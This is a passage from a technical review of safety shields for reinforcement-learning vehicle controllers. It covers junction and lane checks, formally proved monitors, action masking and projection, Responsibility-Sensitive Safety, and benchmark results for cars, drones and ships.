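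Junctions need a different check because the danger there comes from the side. For every vehicle within 50 metres, the program finds the conflict zone, which is the part of the learning car's route that the other vehicle could also enter. It predicts the earliest moment the other vehicle could get there and treats the zone as occupied from then on. An action passes only if the car's path, including its fallback, stays out of occupied zones. The fallback is either to brake to a standstill or to accelerate as hard as possible until the car has left the junction, then brake.

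This rule can make the ego vehicle wait even when the other driver must give way. Suppose a car is 30 metres from the zone and approaching at 10 metres per second. It would arrive in 3 seconds at constant speed, but in only 1.8 seconds if it accelerated at 8 metres per second squared. The ego vehicle is waiting at the junction and has to travel 20 metres to clear the zone. This takes 2.2 seconds even at full acceleration, so the shield makes it keep waiting.

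Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff tested the method on recordings from three junctions in Aachen, in a dataset called inD. They left out pedestrians and cyclists. They also left out a fourth, more complex junction, because the program ignores traffic lights and signs and a shielded agent there mostly just stopped. To find out what each check contributes, they trained agents with only one of the two. The table gives the range over the three junctions in the test scenes:

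| Agent | Reached the goal | Caused a collision |
|---|---|---|
| No safety check | 44–75% | 1.4–7.2% |
| Lane check only | 55–76% | 1.9–4.6% |
| Junction check only | 30–52% | 2.4–4.9% |
| Both checks | 25–30% | 0.0% |

Only the two checks together eliminated collisions. The lane check alone helped the agent reach its goal at two of the three junctions, probably because it removed actions that were never useful. The junction check caused most of the loss, which Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff attribute to the missing right-of-way rules.

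### Cruise control with proved monitors

Both of these shields compute sets of positions while the car is driving. Theorem proving moves most of the work to the design stage. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) start with a model of the car and a proof, checked by the program KeYmaera X, that a certain range of control choices is safe.

They write the model in differential dynamic logic, which can describe a computer's decisions and the physics of a moving car in one formula. Their introductory example is a car on a straight line:

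v ≥ 0 ∧ A > 0 → [((a := A ∪ a := 0); {p′ = v, v′ = a})*] v ≥ 0

The part before the arrow is the starting condition. Inside the square brackets, the controller sets the acceleration a to either A or zero (∪ means "or"), and then the position p and speed v change according to the laws of motion. The star repeats this any number of times. The brackets mean "after every possible run", and the last part is the property to prove, here that the car never rolls backwards. For cruise control, the property would be that the car does not hit the one in front. Because the variables are real numbers, one proof covers infinitely many states, without a grid.

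From the proof, a method called ModelPlex derives two tests that a computer can run quickly in the moving car:

- The controller monitor tests whether an action is one of the proved choices. In the example, it accepts an acceleration of A or zero and nothing else.
- The model monitor tests whether the car moved as the model predicts. With A = 2 metres per second squared, a car at 10 metres per second must be going at either 12 or 10 one second later. If it is going at 11.5, perhaps because the road climbs, the model is wrong.

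At each step, the program first uses the model monitor to check whether the model correctly described what just happened. If it did, the agent may choose only actions that pass the controller monitor. Fulton and Platzer prove that the agent satisfies the safety property during and after learning, as long as the model stays accurate.

If the model was wrong, the agent is allowed to choose any action. Alshiekh and colleagues' shield also stops blocking actions in this case, but Fulton and Platzer also turn the monitor into a number that measures how far reality has departed from the model. They use this number as a reward that draws the agent back to situations the model describes. In their cruise-control experiments, which they call preliminary, this reduced the number of unsafe states, but it offers no guarantee.

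*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a second paper by the same researchers, covers the case where nobody knows beforehand which model is right. The agent starts with several models, each with its own proof, and takes only actions that are safe under all of them. When an observation contradicts a model, the agent discards that model.

Suppose the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared under one model and at 4 under another, which describes a wet road. From 30 metres per second, it needs 56 metres to stop under the first model and 112.5 under the second, so at the start it must leave room for the longer distance. One firm braking test on a dry road rules out the second model, and from then on the car may follow more closely. One version of the algorithm gives priority to actions that could rule out a model. The guarantee requires that the initial collection includes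 the correct model, that this model stays correct, and that some action is safe under all remaining models. If the road is dry here and wet a kilometre further on, the program may have discarded the wet-road model before the car reaches the wet stretch.

Cruise control has since become a common test for such methods. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (2020) includes a task in which a car must follow another as closely as possible while the leader changes speed at will. Two agents without shields, one of them trained with soft constraints, braked too late and crashed. An agent with a fixed shield braked earliest.

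Researchers can also try to prove that the finished neural network is safe. In 2020, the best available tools failed to verify even one of the networks in that study within half an hour. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, analysed cruise-control networks in 47 to 300 seconds. They found regions in which the first networks were unsafe. After two rounds of improvement, the only unsafe region left was at distances of at most 0.08 on a scale that ran to 100. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies this approach to highway driving. Such a proof covers only one trained network and does not protect the car during training.

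### Correcting steering and acceleration

The agents in Krasowski's driving studies choose from a list of manoeuvres. An agent that sets the steering angle and acceleration directly has infinitely many actions, so a program can't test them one by one. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that computes where the car could end up as a function of the action, solves for the safe actions, and picks the one closest to the agent's proposal.

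For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second might be 11 metres from an obstacle. After one second with acceleration a, it has travelled 10 + 0.5a metres, give or take 0.2 metres for disturbances. It stays clear of the obstacle if 10 + 0.5a + 0.2 < 11, so a must be below 1.6 metres per second squared. If the agent proposes an acceleration of 3, the program reduces it to just under 1.6.

Steering makes these expressions nonlinear, so Kochdumper and colleagues represent them with polynomials plus a bound on the error. The safe actions may also form separate groups, such as passing the obstacle on the left and on the right. The program then needs yes-or-no variables to choose between the groups, which makes the optimisation harder.

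After one second in this example, the car is less than a metre from the obstacle and still moving at more than 11 metres per second. The correction ensured safety only for that second, because the program checked no further ahead. Kochdumper and colleagues acknowledge that their basic method guarantees safety only for a limited time, and they suggest either requiring each plan to end in a safe stop or adding a separate fallback planner.

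Researchers tested the shield on 2,000 recorded traffic scenes from CommonRoad, a collection of driving benchmarks. The agent collided in 10 scenes without the shield and in none with it. It reached its goal in 1,907 scenes without the shield and 1,925 with it. Each correction took 0.043 seconds on average.

Here the shield improved the agent's performance, unlike in the lane-changing and city studies. One likely reason is that the program looked only 0.8 seconds ahead. In that time, a car at 30 metres per second travels 24 metres, less than half its stopping distance. Such a short prediction rules out far fewer actions, but it also gives a weaker guarantee. Beyond 0.8 seconds, the absence of collisions was observed in experiments but not proven.

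Kochdumper and colleagues also ran their shield on a physical car, an F1tenth racer 51 centimetres long that moves at up to half a metre per second. They set the error bounds in the model using data recorded on earlier drives. The car detected obstacles with a laser scanner and computed its corrections on board in 0.14 seconds on average, during which it moves at most 7 centimetres. The trained agent drove into an obstacle without the shield, but went around it and reached the goal when the shield was on. This shows that the calculation can run on a small computer with real sensor data, though the car was tested only at walking pace or less and with nothing else moving.

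### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua's 2017 paper, the source of the surrounded-car example, presents Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a complete theory of who is to blame for a crash. RSS makes five common-sense rules precise: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, give way even to someone who wrongly takes priority, be careful where you can't see, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

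The first rule has its own safe distance:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·α·ρ² + (v_r + α·ρ)²/(2β) − v_f²/(2b)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the response time. The formula assumes that the rear car may accelerate at up to α during the response time and then brakes at β or more, while the front car brakes at up to b. With α = 0 and β = b, it reduces to the safe distance used so far.

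The required distance depends heavily on the difference between β and b. If the rear car in the 32-metre example may accelerate at 3 metres per second squared during the response time and is then only required to brake at 4, the distance rises to about 100 metres. A low β spares passengers harsh braking, but few drivers leave a gap of 100 metres, and others would keep moving into it.

RSS defines a sideways safe distance in a similar way. A situation is dangerous only if both distances are too short, so two cars side by side in separate lanes are fine. In a dangerous situation, the car must brake if the distance ahead was still safe just before the danger began, or stop moving sideways if the sideways distance was.

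This works well as a shield around a learned policy. As long as no situation is dangerous, the program leaves the policy's actions unchanged. When one becomes dangerous, it limits acceleration or steering to the required response. It doesn't have to predict other cars' paths, because the formula already allows for the policy's worst possible action during the response time. If all road users respond properly, no collisions happen, and if only the ego vehicle does, it doesn't cause one. This guarantee is strict, but it depends on the values of ρ, α, β and b, which the theory doesn't supply.

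CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, has an RSS-based safety module, as Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) mention in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving in the CARLA Simulator*.

*Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (Cosner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also divides responsibility between road users, but learns each party's share from driving data. Its filter uses a control barrier function, whose value is positive in safe states and must not be reduced too quickly by the car's actions. Because the other driver shares responsibility for safety, the car can avoid worst-case assumptions and drive less timidly. But the learned share reflects what drivers usually do, so the car is protected only if the driver it meets behaves the same way.

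### New driving shields in 2025 and 2026

The most recent driving study with a rule-based filter is *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* by Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026). The agent can speed up, slow down, keep its speed or change lanes. The filter checks whether the car is a safe distance from four vehicles, the ones directly ahead and behind in its own lane and in the neighbouring lane. A 16-row table lists the permitted actions for each combination of results. For example, if only the vehicle in front is too close, the agent may slow down or change lanes.

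The table has not been proven safe. It is based on the current distances, with no check that a permitted action leads to a state that also has a safe action. If all four distances are too short, the only permitted action is to keep the current speed, which does nothing to restore the distance to the car in front. Yan and colleagues also use the safe-distance rules in the reward.

In their CARLA experiments with ordinary traffic, an agent with such a filter had no collisions on two-lane and multi-lane roads or when joining and leaving the highway. They then made some of the other cars force their way into the agent's lane. The shielded agent completed 92.9% of the two-lane episodes without a collision, compared with 5% for an unshielded agent. On the multi-lane road, the shielded agent collided in 13.4% of episodes. The count includes every collision, whoever caused it, so some of these might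 not violate legal safety. In all these tests, the agent could drive at no more than 10 metres per second (36 km/h), which is slow for a highway.

The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) reports on probabilistic shielding for a self-parking car and calls this the first use of shields for collision avoidance in a realistic driving simulator. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) continues Fulton and Platzer's work with proofs that contain adjustable parameters. *SanDRA* checks decisions against traffic rules in temporal logic, but those decisions don't come from a reinforcement learning agent.

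### Which traffic rules the shields cover

| Method | What it enforces | Tested on | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane changing (2020) | No collision, safe distance | highD recordings | Hard, within the assumed physical limits |
| City driving (2022) | Safe distance, speed limit, keeping out of occupied junctions | inD recordings, without pedestrians or cyclists | Hard, under the same condition |
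| Fulton and Platzer | Whatever property the proof covers, here no collision with the car ahead | Simple cruise-control model | Hard while the model is accurate |
| Kochdumper and colleagues | No collision | CommonRoad scenes, small physical car | Hard for 0.8 or 2 seconds ahead |
| RSS | Proper response to danger, including right of way | Available as a module in CARLA | Hard for the chosen parameters |
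| *Towards Responsible AI* | No collision while parking | Realistic driving simulator | Probabilistic |
| Yan and colleagues | Safe distance | CARLA | Empirical |

None of these methods enforces a traffic code. Most enforce one or two rules about distance, and Alshiekh and colleagues' car only had to avoid walls. None covers traffic lights, stop signs, pedestrian crossings or the ban on overtaking on the wrong side. The ship shield covers a larger share of the traffic rules at sea, partly because it deals with only one other vessel.

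Maierhofer and colleagues have written many of the German rules for motorways and junctions in temporal logic, but each rule adds a check that has to finish within a fraction of a second, and each additional road user can bring in duties of its own. Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff list the remaining urban rules as future work. They expect right-of-way rules to make their shield less cautious, because it could then assume that drivers who must give way will do so.

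Most research on learning cars doesn't aim for a hard guarantee. Delavari and colleagues reviewed around 100 papers that use CARLA and found that more than 80% rely on model-free methods, in which the agent learns from experience without a model of how the world responds. Such an agent can still have a shield, as Krasowski's do, but someone has to supply the safety model. The usual measures of success are how often the car arrives, how often it crashes, how far it strays from its lane, and an overall driving score. These measures describe what happened on the test drives, and Delavari and colleagues list safety guarantees among the open problems.

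A shield for the full traffic code would also have to restrict the fallback. Section 4(1) of the German regulations, the source of the safe-distance rule, also forbids drivers to brake hard without a compelling reason, and section 18 forbids stopping on a motorway. A shield that brakes to a standstill because of something another car could have done, but was never going to do, may break both rules without preventing a collision. The proofs described here don't cover this, because their specifications don't contain those rules. Adding them would require an order of priority, like the one in the rulebook for ships.

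## How does the shield intervene, and what does that do to learning?

A shield has to keep the agent from executing unverified actions. Krasowski and Althoff's ship agent chooses only from verified actions, while Kochdumper and colleagues let their agent propose any action and then correct unverified proposals. Both methods give the same guarantee, because only verified actions reach the vehicle. But they give the agent different experience to learn from, and some combinations of shield and learning algorithm work badly.

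### Masking, replacement and projection

Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three types of intervention. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and let V(s) be the verified action set.

Masking sets the probability of every unverified action to zero and scales up the others until they add up to 1. For each a in V(s), the new probability is

π_m(a|s) = π(a|s) / Σ π(b|s), with the sum over all b in V(s).

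Replacement leaves the policy unchanged. If the agent picks an unverified action, the shield executes a substitute ψ(s), either a random draw from V(s) or a fixed fail-safe action such as full braking.

Projection executes the verified action closest to the agent's choice, which is the b in V(s) with the smallest distance dist(a, b).

For example, suppose a car's agent can brake hard (−4 metres per second squared), brake gently (−2), hold its speed (0) or accelerate (+2), and the shield can verify only the two braking actions. The table shows how often the car executes each action.

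| | Brake hard | Brake gently | Hold speed | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy without a shield | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Masking | 33% | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Replacement by a random verified action | 45% | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| Replacement by hard braking | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Projection | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0% |

The policy picks an unverified action 70% of the time. Random replacement splits this 70% evenly between the two braking actions, while projection always replaces the unverified action with gentle braking, because that is closer than hard braking to both holding speed and accelerating. With the same policy and verified set, the car brakes hard from 10% to 80% of the time, depending on how the shield intervenes.

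Alshiekh and colleagues use the older terms "preemptive" for a shield that acts before the agent chooses (masking) and "post-posed" for one that acts afterwards (replacement or projection). Engineers can attach a post-posed shield to an already trained agent, and the agent needs no information about the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues also suggest letting the agent submit a ranked list of actions. If the agent in the example ranks accelerating first, holding speed second and gentle braking third, the shield brakes gently, because that is the highest-ranked action it can verify.

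The methods also differ in how much the shield computes. Fail-safe replacement checks only the action the agent picked, whereas a mask over a list of actions must check every one. Projection has to solve an optimisation problem at each step. In Krasowski and colleagues' experiments, small rounding errors sometimes made this problem unsolvable, so projection needed a fallback. Projection also needs a meaningful measure of distance between actions. Accelerations have one, but it is hard to say whether "change to the left lane" is closer to "change to the right lane" or to "brake".

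### How the shield changes exploration

The differences are easier to see with a continuous range of actions. Suppose the agent picks a steering angle between −10 and +10 degrees, and the shield verifies the angles from −4 to +4. The policy samples from a bell curve with a mean of 5 degrees and a standard deviation of 2, so about 69% of its proposals are above +4.

Projection turns all these proposals into +4. The agent therefore tries the border of the verified range repeatedly and learns much less about the actions inside it. Krasowski and colleagues also observed that an action on the border often leads to a state with few verified actions. A few unverified proposals in a row can then leave the agent with hardly any choice, like the car at the red light that could only brake.

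Random replacement spreads the 69% evenly over the range from −4 to +4. This encourages exploration, but the agent can't fully use what it has learned, because a random action replaces each unverified proposal. With fail-safe replacement, the agent experiences the fail-safe action far more often than its policy would choose it.

To mask a continuous range, Krasowski and colleagues rescale it. If the full range runs from a_min to a_max and the verified range from v_min to v_max, the car executes

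(a − a_min) · (v_max − v_min) / (a_max − a_min) + v_min.

In the example this comes to 0.4 times the proposed angle, so a proposal of 7 degrees becomes 2.8. The bell curve keeps its shape, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.8, and no probability piles up at the border. But the mask also changes proposals that the shield could have verified. A proposal of 3 degrees, for example, becomes 1.2.

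### What the agent learns from a correction

A learning algorithm works with records of what happened: the state, the action, the reward and the next state. After a correction there are two candidates for the action. If the agent proposed accelerating and the shield braked gently, Krasowski and colleagues see four ways to train on this:

- **The agent's own action.** The record states that accelerating produced the results of gentle braking.
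- **Its own action with a penalty.** The record is the same, but the reward is lower because the shield had to intervene.
- **The executed action.** The record states that gentle braking produced these results.
- **Both.** The agent trains on the penalised record and on the record of the executed action.

Training on the agent's own action is consistent even when the shield executes a different one, because the shield is part of the agent's environment. In that environment, choosing "accelerate" does cause gentle braking. The drawback is that accelerating and braking gently then earn the same reward, so the reward does not favor the action that complies.

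Which option works depends on the algorithm. On-policy algorithms, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), estimate how to improve the current policy from actions that this policy picked, but the executed actions include the shield's replacements. In the four-action example, random replacement makes the car brake hard 45% of the time, although the policy picks hard braking only 10% of the time. PPO trained on the executed actions would therefore give hard braking 4.5 times its proper weight. Off-policy algorithms, such as deep Q-networks and TD3 (a method for continuous actions), learn from stored experience that may come from a different policy, so they should tolerate executed actions better.

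A mask over a list of actions avoids the conflict, since the agent's action is always the one the car executes. But an algorithm like a deep Q-network needs a small change. It estimates the return Q(s, a) of each action and moves the estimate towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state. With a mask, the maximum must cover only the verified actions in s′. Otherwise the estimate depends on future actions that the shield will never allow.

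### Why the shield has to stay

An agent whose actions are corrected by a shield can finish training without having learned the rule. According to Alshiekh and colleagues, this can happen with a post-posed shield when an unsafe proposal earns the reward of the safe action that replaced it. The best policy may well then include unsafe proposals, since they do no harm as long as the shield corrects them. A penalty discourages such proposals but doesn't guarantee that the final policy has none. The shield therefore has to remain active after training, with or without a penalty.

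A masked agent also needs its shield, as the lane-changing agents showed when they had to drive without theirs.

Adding a shield only after training can also cause problems. Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent trained without a shield may come to rely on unsafe states or actions. If a shield then blocks these, the agent may perform poorly or fail because it never learned a safe alternative. Krasowski and Althoff's ship agents also did worse when shielded only after training.

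### The 2023 benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three types of intervention in two simulated tasks, balancing an upside-down pendulum and keeping a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) hovering in place while random disturbances pushed it. The quadrotor could move only in a vertical plane, which left six state variables and two action variables. For each task, they computed a region in which a controller can keep the system forever, and every shield used the same region. They trained agents with five set-ups: TD3, a deep Q-network, soft actor-critic (another off-policy method), PPO with a continuous range of actions, and PPO with a list of actions. They ran each configuration with ten random seeds.

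No shielded agent left the safe region during training or testing. In the quadrotor tests, the three unshielded agents with continuous actions had violation rates of 94% to 96%.

In the quadrotor task, random replacement earned the highest reward and needed the fewest interventions on average across the five set-ups, but the ranking varied a lot from one set-up to another. The table shows the average reward in the quadrotor tests for three of the set-ups, trained on the agent's own action. Values closer to zero are better.

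| Set-up | Random replacement | Fail-safe replacement | Projection | Masking | No shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous range | −0.39 | −0.27 | −0.31 | −0.43 | −0.86 |
| PPO, list of actions | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.34 | −0.25 | −0.11 |
| TD3 | −0.19 | −0.26 | −0.25 | −0.16 | −0.90 |

Masking was the best shield for TD3 but the worst for PPO with a continuous range of actions. When PPO chose from a list of actions, the unshielded agent did slightly better than any of the shielded ones, and it didn't violate the safety condition in the tests either.

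The choice of training record mattered about as much as the type of shield, at least for PPO. With random replacement in the quadrotor task, the results were:

| Trained on | PPO (continuous): reward | PPO: share of steps corrected | TD3: reward | TD3: share of steps corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own action | −0.39 | 23% | −0.19 | 12% |
| Own action with a penalty | −0.28 | 10% | −0.21 | 13% |
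| Executed action | −0.43 | 86% | −0.18 | 7% |
| Both | −0.36 | 41% | −0.21 | 6% |

PPO trained on executed actions barely learned to comply, and the shield ended up choosing the action in 86% of steps. TD3 performed well when trained the same way, and its four rewards are too close to rank. One would expect this difference because PPO is on-policy and TD3 is off-policy.

The penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions in all five set-ups, for both replacement and projection. Even a constant penalty helped. Krasowski and colleagues recommend it as the default but warn that it could fail in other tasks, because an agent may find unintended ways to avoid the penalty.

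### From balancing to traffic

Krasowski and colleagues expect their results to carry over to real systems because engineers often describe a complex system with a simple model plus a disturbance. This is a fair argument for the safety result, which follows from the proof anyway, but a weaker one for the ranking of the methods.

In a balancing task, the target state lies inside the safe region, so a shield that pushes the agent back also pushes it towards its goal. In traffic, safety and reward often conflict, as they did for the city-driving agents that waited at junctions instead of reaching their destinations. The safe region in the benchmark also never changes, while a car's verified actions depend on what everyone else on the road might do. Random replacement, which performed best on average, has to draw from the whole verified set, and that set may take too long to compute in traffic.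 A car may then have only its fail-safe action. Krasowski and colleagues say that research has concentrated on keeping systems stable and avoiding obstacles, and that real rules, such as waiting at a red light and then moving off promptly, are more complex.

A later experiment gives another reason for caution, because masking clearly did better than replacement. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) included a task in which an agent must reach a goal while a round obstacle blocks the direct path. The task is still very unlike traffic, but here the shield keeps the agent from going straight to its goal. All agents used PPO. Random replacement averaged −60 in the tests, only a little better than the −71 of an agent without a shield, while three new forms of masking averaged −20, −14 and +19. The scores of individual runs varied by about 20 points, so the order among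 the masks is uncertain.

### Better masks for continuous actions

The mask in the 2023 benchmark required the verified actions to form a box with the same centre as the full range. If an obstacle on the right leaves the steering angles from −10 to +4 verified, such a mask can use only −4 to +4. Boxes also fit badly when actions depend on each other, as when a car may be able to steer sharply or accelerate hard, but not both at once. Stolz and colleagues often found no usable box in one of their quadrotor tasks.

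Their masks work with any convex set, which means a set without dents or gaps. The ray mask pulls each action towards the centre c of the verified set:

executed action = c + (λ_V / λ_A) · (a − c)

Here λ_V is the distance from the centre of the verified set to its edge in the direction of a, and λ_A is the distance from the same centre to the edge of the full range. If steering angles from −10 to +4 degrees are verified, the centre is −3. For a proposal of +7, λ_V is 7 and λ_A is 13, so the car steers −3 + (7/13) · 10, or about 2.4 degrees. To the left of the centre, both edges are at −10, so the mask leaves proposals there unchanged.

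The generator mask describes the verified set by a centre and several directions. The agent picks a number between −1 and 1 for each direction, and every combination gives a verified action. The distributional mask is the most similar to removing unverified actions from a list. It cuts off the part of the agent's bell curve over actions that lies outside the verified set and draws an action from the rest.

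Stolz and colleagues tested the masks in four tasks, again with ten seeds each. In the flat quadrotor task, the masks and random replacement earned nearly the same reward (−0.23 to −0.26), so replacement's advantage in the earlier benchmark may have come partly from the crude mask used there. In a task where a two-legged robot had to walk within a power limit, more than 92% of possible actions broke the limit. The ray mask scored 1,942 on average and the generator mask 1,444, compared with 235 for random replacement and about 1 for an agent that had to start again after every violation.

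In the walking task, the generator mask took 1.6 times as long to run as unmasked PPO, the ray mask 2.7 times and random replacement 2.5 times. The distributional mask was about 170 times slower, so Stolz and colleagues left it out of that comparison. For driving, the restriction to convex sets may be a bigger problem than speed. When a car can pass an obstacle on either side, the verified actions form separate groups, and none of these masks lets the agent choose from all of them.

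### When corrections hide the way back

Projection can keep a policy from learning to correct actions outside the verified range. Many algorithms for continuous actions train two networks. The critic estimates an action's return, and the actor, which is the policy, shifts its actions in the direction that raises this estimate. Suppose the best steering angle is +1, the verified range is −4 to +4, and the actor proposes +7. Proposals of +6, +7 and +8 all become +4 and bring the same return. A perfect critic's estimate would therefore be flat around +7, and the actor would have no indication that it should steer less.

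Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing and compare two ways of training with it. In one, the projection is part of the environment, and the critic has to learn its effect from data. In the other, it is part of the policy, and the algorithm computes how the executed action changes with the proposed one. They prove that the best achievable return is the same either way. For some algorithms with random policies, the individual training steps are also identical.

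For deterministic policies, it matters whether the projection belongs to the environment or the policy. When it belongs to the environment, a perfect critic would be flat in this region, but a real critic is usually inaccurate enough to leave some slope. When it belongs to the policy, moving the proposal from 7 to 7.1 doesn't change the executed action, so the derivative of that action with respect to the proposal is exactly zero, however accurate the critic is. Consistent with this analysis, aliasing did more harm in the experiments when the projection was part of the policy.

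The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, such as w · (proposed − executed)², where w sets its strength. Proposing +7 incurs a penalty of 9w and proposing +6 incurs 4w, so training again pushes the actor towards the verified range. Markgraf and colleagues found that, with suitable remedies, putting the projection in the policy can match or beat putting it in the environment.

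Walter and colleagues also compute derivatives through the simulator, so the algorithm can calculate directly how the reward depends on the action. In a quadrotor task, this method reached an average return of −157 without a shield but only −333 with projection. Adding a term for the size of the correction made training with projection perform as well as unshielded training. However, in a pendulum task, projection made training about five times slower, and a ray mask made it about ten times slower.

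Aliasing can also stop training. According to *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), if a filter merges much of the action range early on, the critic learns that the action makes no difference, and the actor stops improving. In the study's task of balancing a pole on a cart, no run stalled when the agent received a penalty and its critic trained on the agent's own actions.

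A mask over a list of actions doesn't merge proposals in this way, but it can leave the agent too little to learn from. For example, while Krasowski and Althoff's ship is the stand-on vessel, the agent has only one action and nothing to compare it with.

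## What does a strict shield cost, and would a rule-based reward do instead?

Krasowski and Althoff measured how much less often their ship arrives with the shield, and how much longer it takes. They also compared the shield with a simpler alternative, an agent that may take any action but loses reward when it gets into danger.

### Three agents and 2,000 encounters

Critical encounters are rare in recorded ship traffic, so Krasowski and Althoff generated 2,000 encounters at random. The two ships start 2 to 3.5 kilometres from the place where they would come closest, moving at 3 to 7 metres per second. The other ship sails an almost straight line at almost constant speed and doesn't react to the ego vessel. The goal area measures 400 by 60 metres. Krasowski and Althoff used 1,400 of the encounters for training and the other 600 for testing.

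Three kinds of agent learned to sail in these encounters, all with PPO:

- The plain agent gets the rewards for progress, speed and arrival and the penalty for a collision, but nothing in its reward refers to the COLREGS.
- The rule-reward agent also pays a penalty that grows as the other ship becomes more threatening.
- The shielded agent has the same reward as the rule-reward agent, and the shield restricts its actions from the first training step.

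Krasowski and Althoff trained each kind of agent ten times, with a different random seed and three million steps each time. They tested every trained agent on the 600 encounters, which gave 6,000 test voyages per kind. They also tested the first two kinds with a shield switched on only after training.

| Agent | Reached the goal | Average length | Collided | Violations per voyage | Steps under emergency control |
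|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no shield | 86.8% | 566 s | 3.13% | 2.65 | – |
| Rule reward, no shield | 90.7% | 544 s | 2.85% | 2.24 | – |
| Shielded throughout | 86.3% | 647 s | 0% | 0 | 6.2% |
| Plain, shield added late | 44.0% | 678 s | 0% | 0 | 10.1% |
| Rule reward, shield added late | 47.6% | 702 s | 0% | 0 | 10.0% |

Krasowski and Althoff count a violation for every ten-second step in which a stand-on vessel neglects its duty, but only one for a whole give-way encounter without a proper manoeuvre. A stand-on vessel that neglects its duty for a minute and a half therefore adds nine violations, so a count of 2.24 doesn't mean that a typical voyage broke two rules.

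The shielded and rule-reward agents have the same reward, so the shield accounts for the difference between them. The shielded ship reached its goal 4.4 percentage points less often than the rule-reward ship, and its voyages lasted 103 seconds (19%) longer. Over 1,000 voyages, it would have 44 fewer arrivals and about 28 fewer collisions. The shielded and plain agents arrived almost equally often.

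Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how bad a collision is relative to a missed arrival. Training gave +50 for an arrival and −50 for a collision, so over 1,000 voyages the shielded agent loses 2,200 points from fewer arrivals and gains only about 1,425 from fewer collisions. The unshielded agents also ended training with slightly higher rewards. These rewards give an agent no incentive to learn the shielded behaviour on its own, even though any shipowner would prefer it.

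Krasowski and Althoff suggest that the shielded agent's task is harder, because it often has to complete an avoidance manoeuvre before it may steer freely, and that it explores less. Its inputs may also be part of the problem, because the 27 numbers it receives don't include the state of the statechart, which determines the available actions. The agent has to infer from the ships' positions whether it is free to steer, but the convergence argument for shielded learning requires it to see the shield's state.

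### Adding the shield after training

Switching the shield on after training roughly halved the arrival rate, from 86.8% to 44.0% for the plain agent and from 90.7% to 47.6% for the rule-reward agent. The third agent arrived 86.3% of the time with the same shield, so most encounters were solvable under its restrictions.

The likely cause, according to Krasowski and Althoff, is a shift in the states the agent encounters. An agent trained without the shield learns to sail more or less directly to the goal. When the shield then forces it into a wide turn or an emergency manoeuvre, it ends up far from the direct path, on a heading it rarely or never had in training. Training has hardly shaped the actions its network outputs there.

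A similar problem affects the choice among verified actions. Suppose the unshielded policy gives a sharp right turn a probability of 0.1% and a gentler one 0.3%. These probabilities are mostly left over from early training, since the agent hardly ever took either turn. If the shield allows only these two actions, masking scales their probabilities up to 25% and 75%, so the ship's choice between them depends on an accidental preference.

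Many of the late-shielded ships that failed must have left the permitted area or come to a stop. No ship collided, and running out of time can't explain all the failures. An episode can last up to 1,700 seconds, so if every failed voyage of the plain agent had run out of time, the average length would have been at least 950 seconds, but it was 678. This is consistent with the explanation that the agent doesn't know how to get back on course, but Krasowski and Althoff report no experiment that isolates the cause. A short period of further training with the shield on would test this explanation.

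### The recorded encounters

The results were different for the 49 encounters from recorded traffic off the US coast. Krasowski and Althoff replaced one ship in each encounter with the ego vessel, which started about 2 kilometres before the point of closest approach and had its goal about 2 kilometres after it. None of the agents had trained on recorded traffic.

| Agent | Reached the goal | Average length | Collided | Violations per voyage | Steps under emergency control |
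|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no shield | 83.1% | 563 s | 0.41% | 0.75 | – |
| Rule reward, no shield | 84.7% | 550 s | 0.41% | 0.82 | – |
| Shielded throughout | 78.2% | 630 s | 0% | 0 | 3.0% |
| Plain, shield added late | 78.3% | 591 s | 0% | 0 | 2.4% |
| Rule reward, shield added late | 82.4% | 565 s | 0% | 0 | 1.8% |

On the recorded encounters, adding the shield after training lowered the arrival rate by only 4.8 points for the plain agent and 2.3 for the rule-reward agent. Both still arrived at least as often as the agent trained with the shield. Krasowski and Althoff compared arrival rates with paired t-tests and found no significant difference (p = 0.951 for the plain agent and 0.248 for the rule-reward agent). They conclude that the recorded encounters are less critical than the constructed ones. The lower violation counts and rarer use of the emergency controller support this.

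The benefit of training with the shield depends on how often the shield has to intervene. Attaching a shield to an existing policy would be reasonable for encounters like the recorded ones, but a ship that regularly meets hard cases needs a policy trained with the shield.

The collision figures for the recorded encounters are weak evidence. With ten seeds, 49 encounters give 490 voyages per kind of agent, and 0.41% of 490 is two collisions. An agent with that collision rate would have about a 13% chance of no collisions in 490 voyages. The two collisions may also come from the same encounter with two different seeds. The constructed tests are much stronger evidence about collisions, since 2.85% of 6,000 voyages is 171 collisions. The recorded tests do show a clear difference in rule violations, because the unshielded agents averaged 0.75 and 0.82 per voyage.

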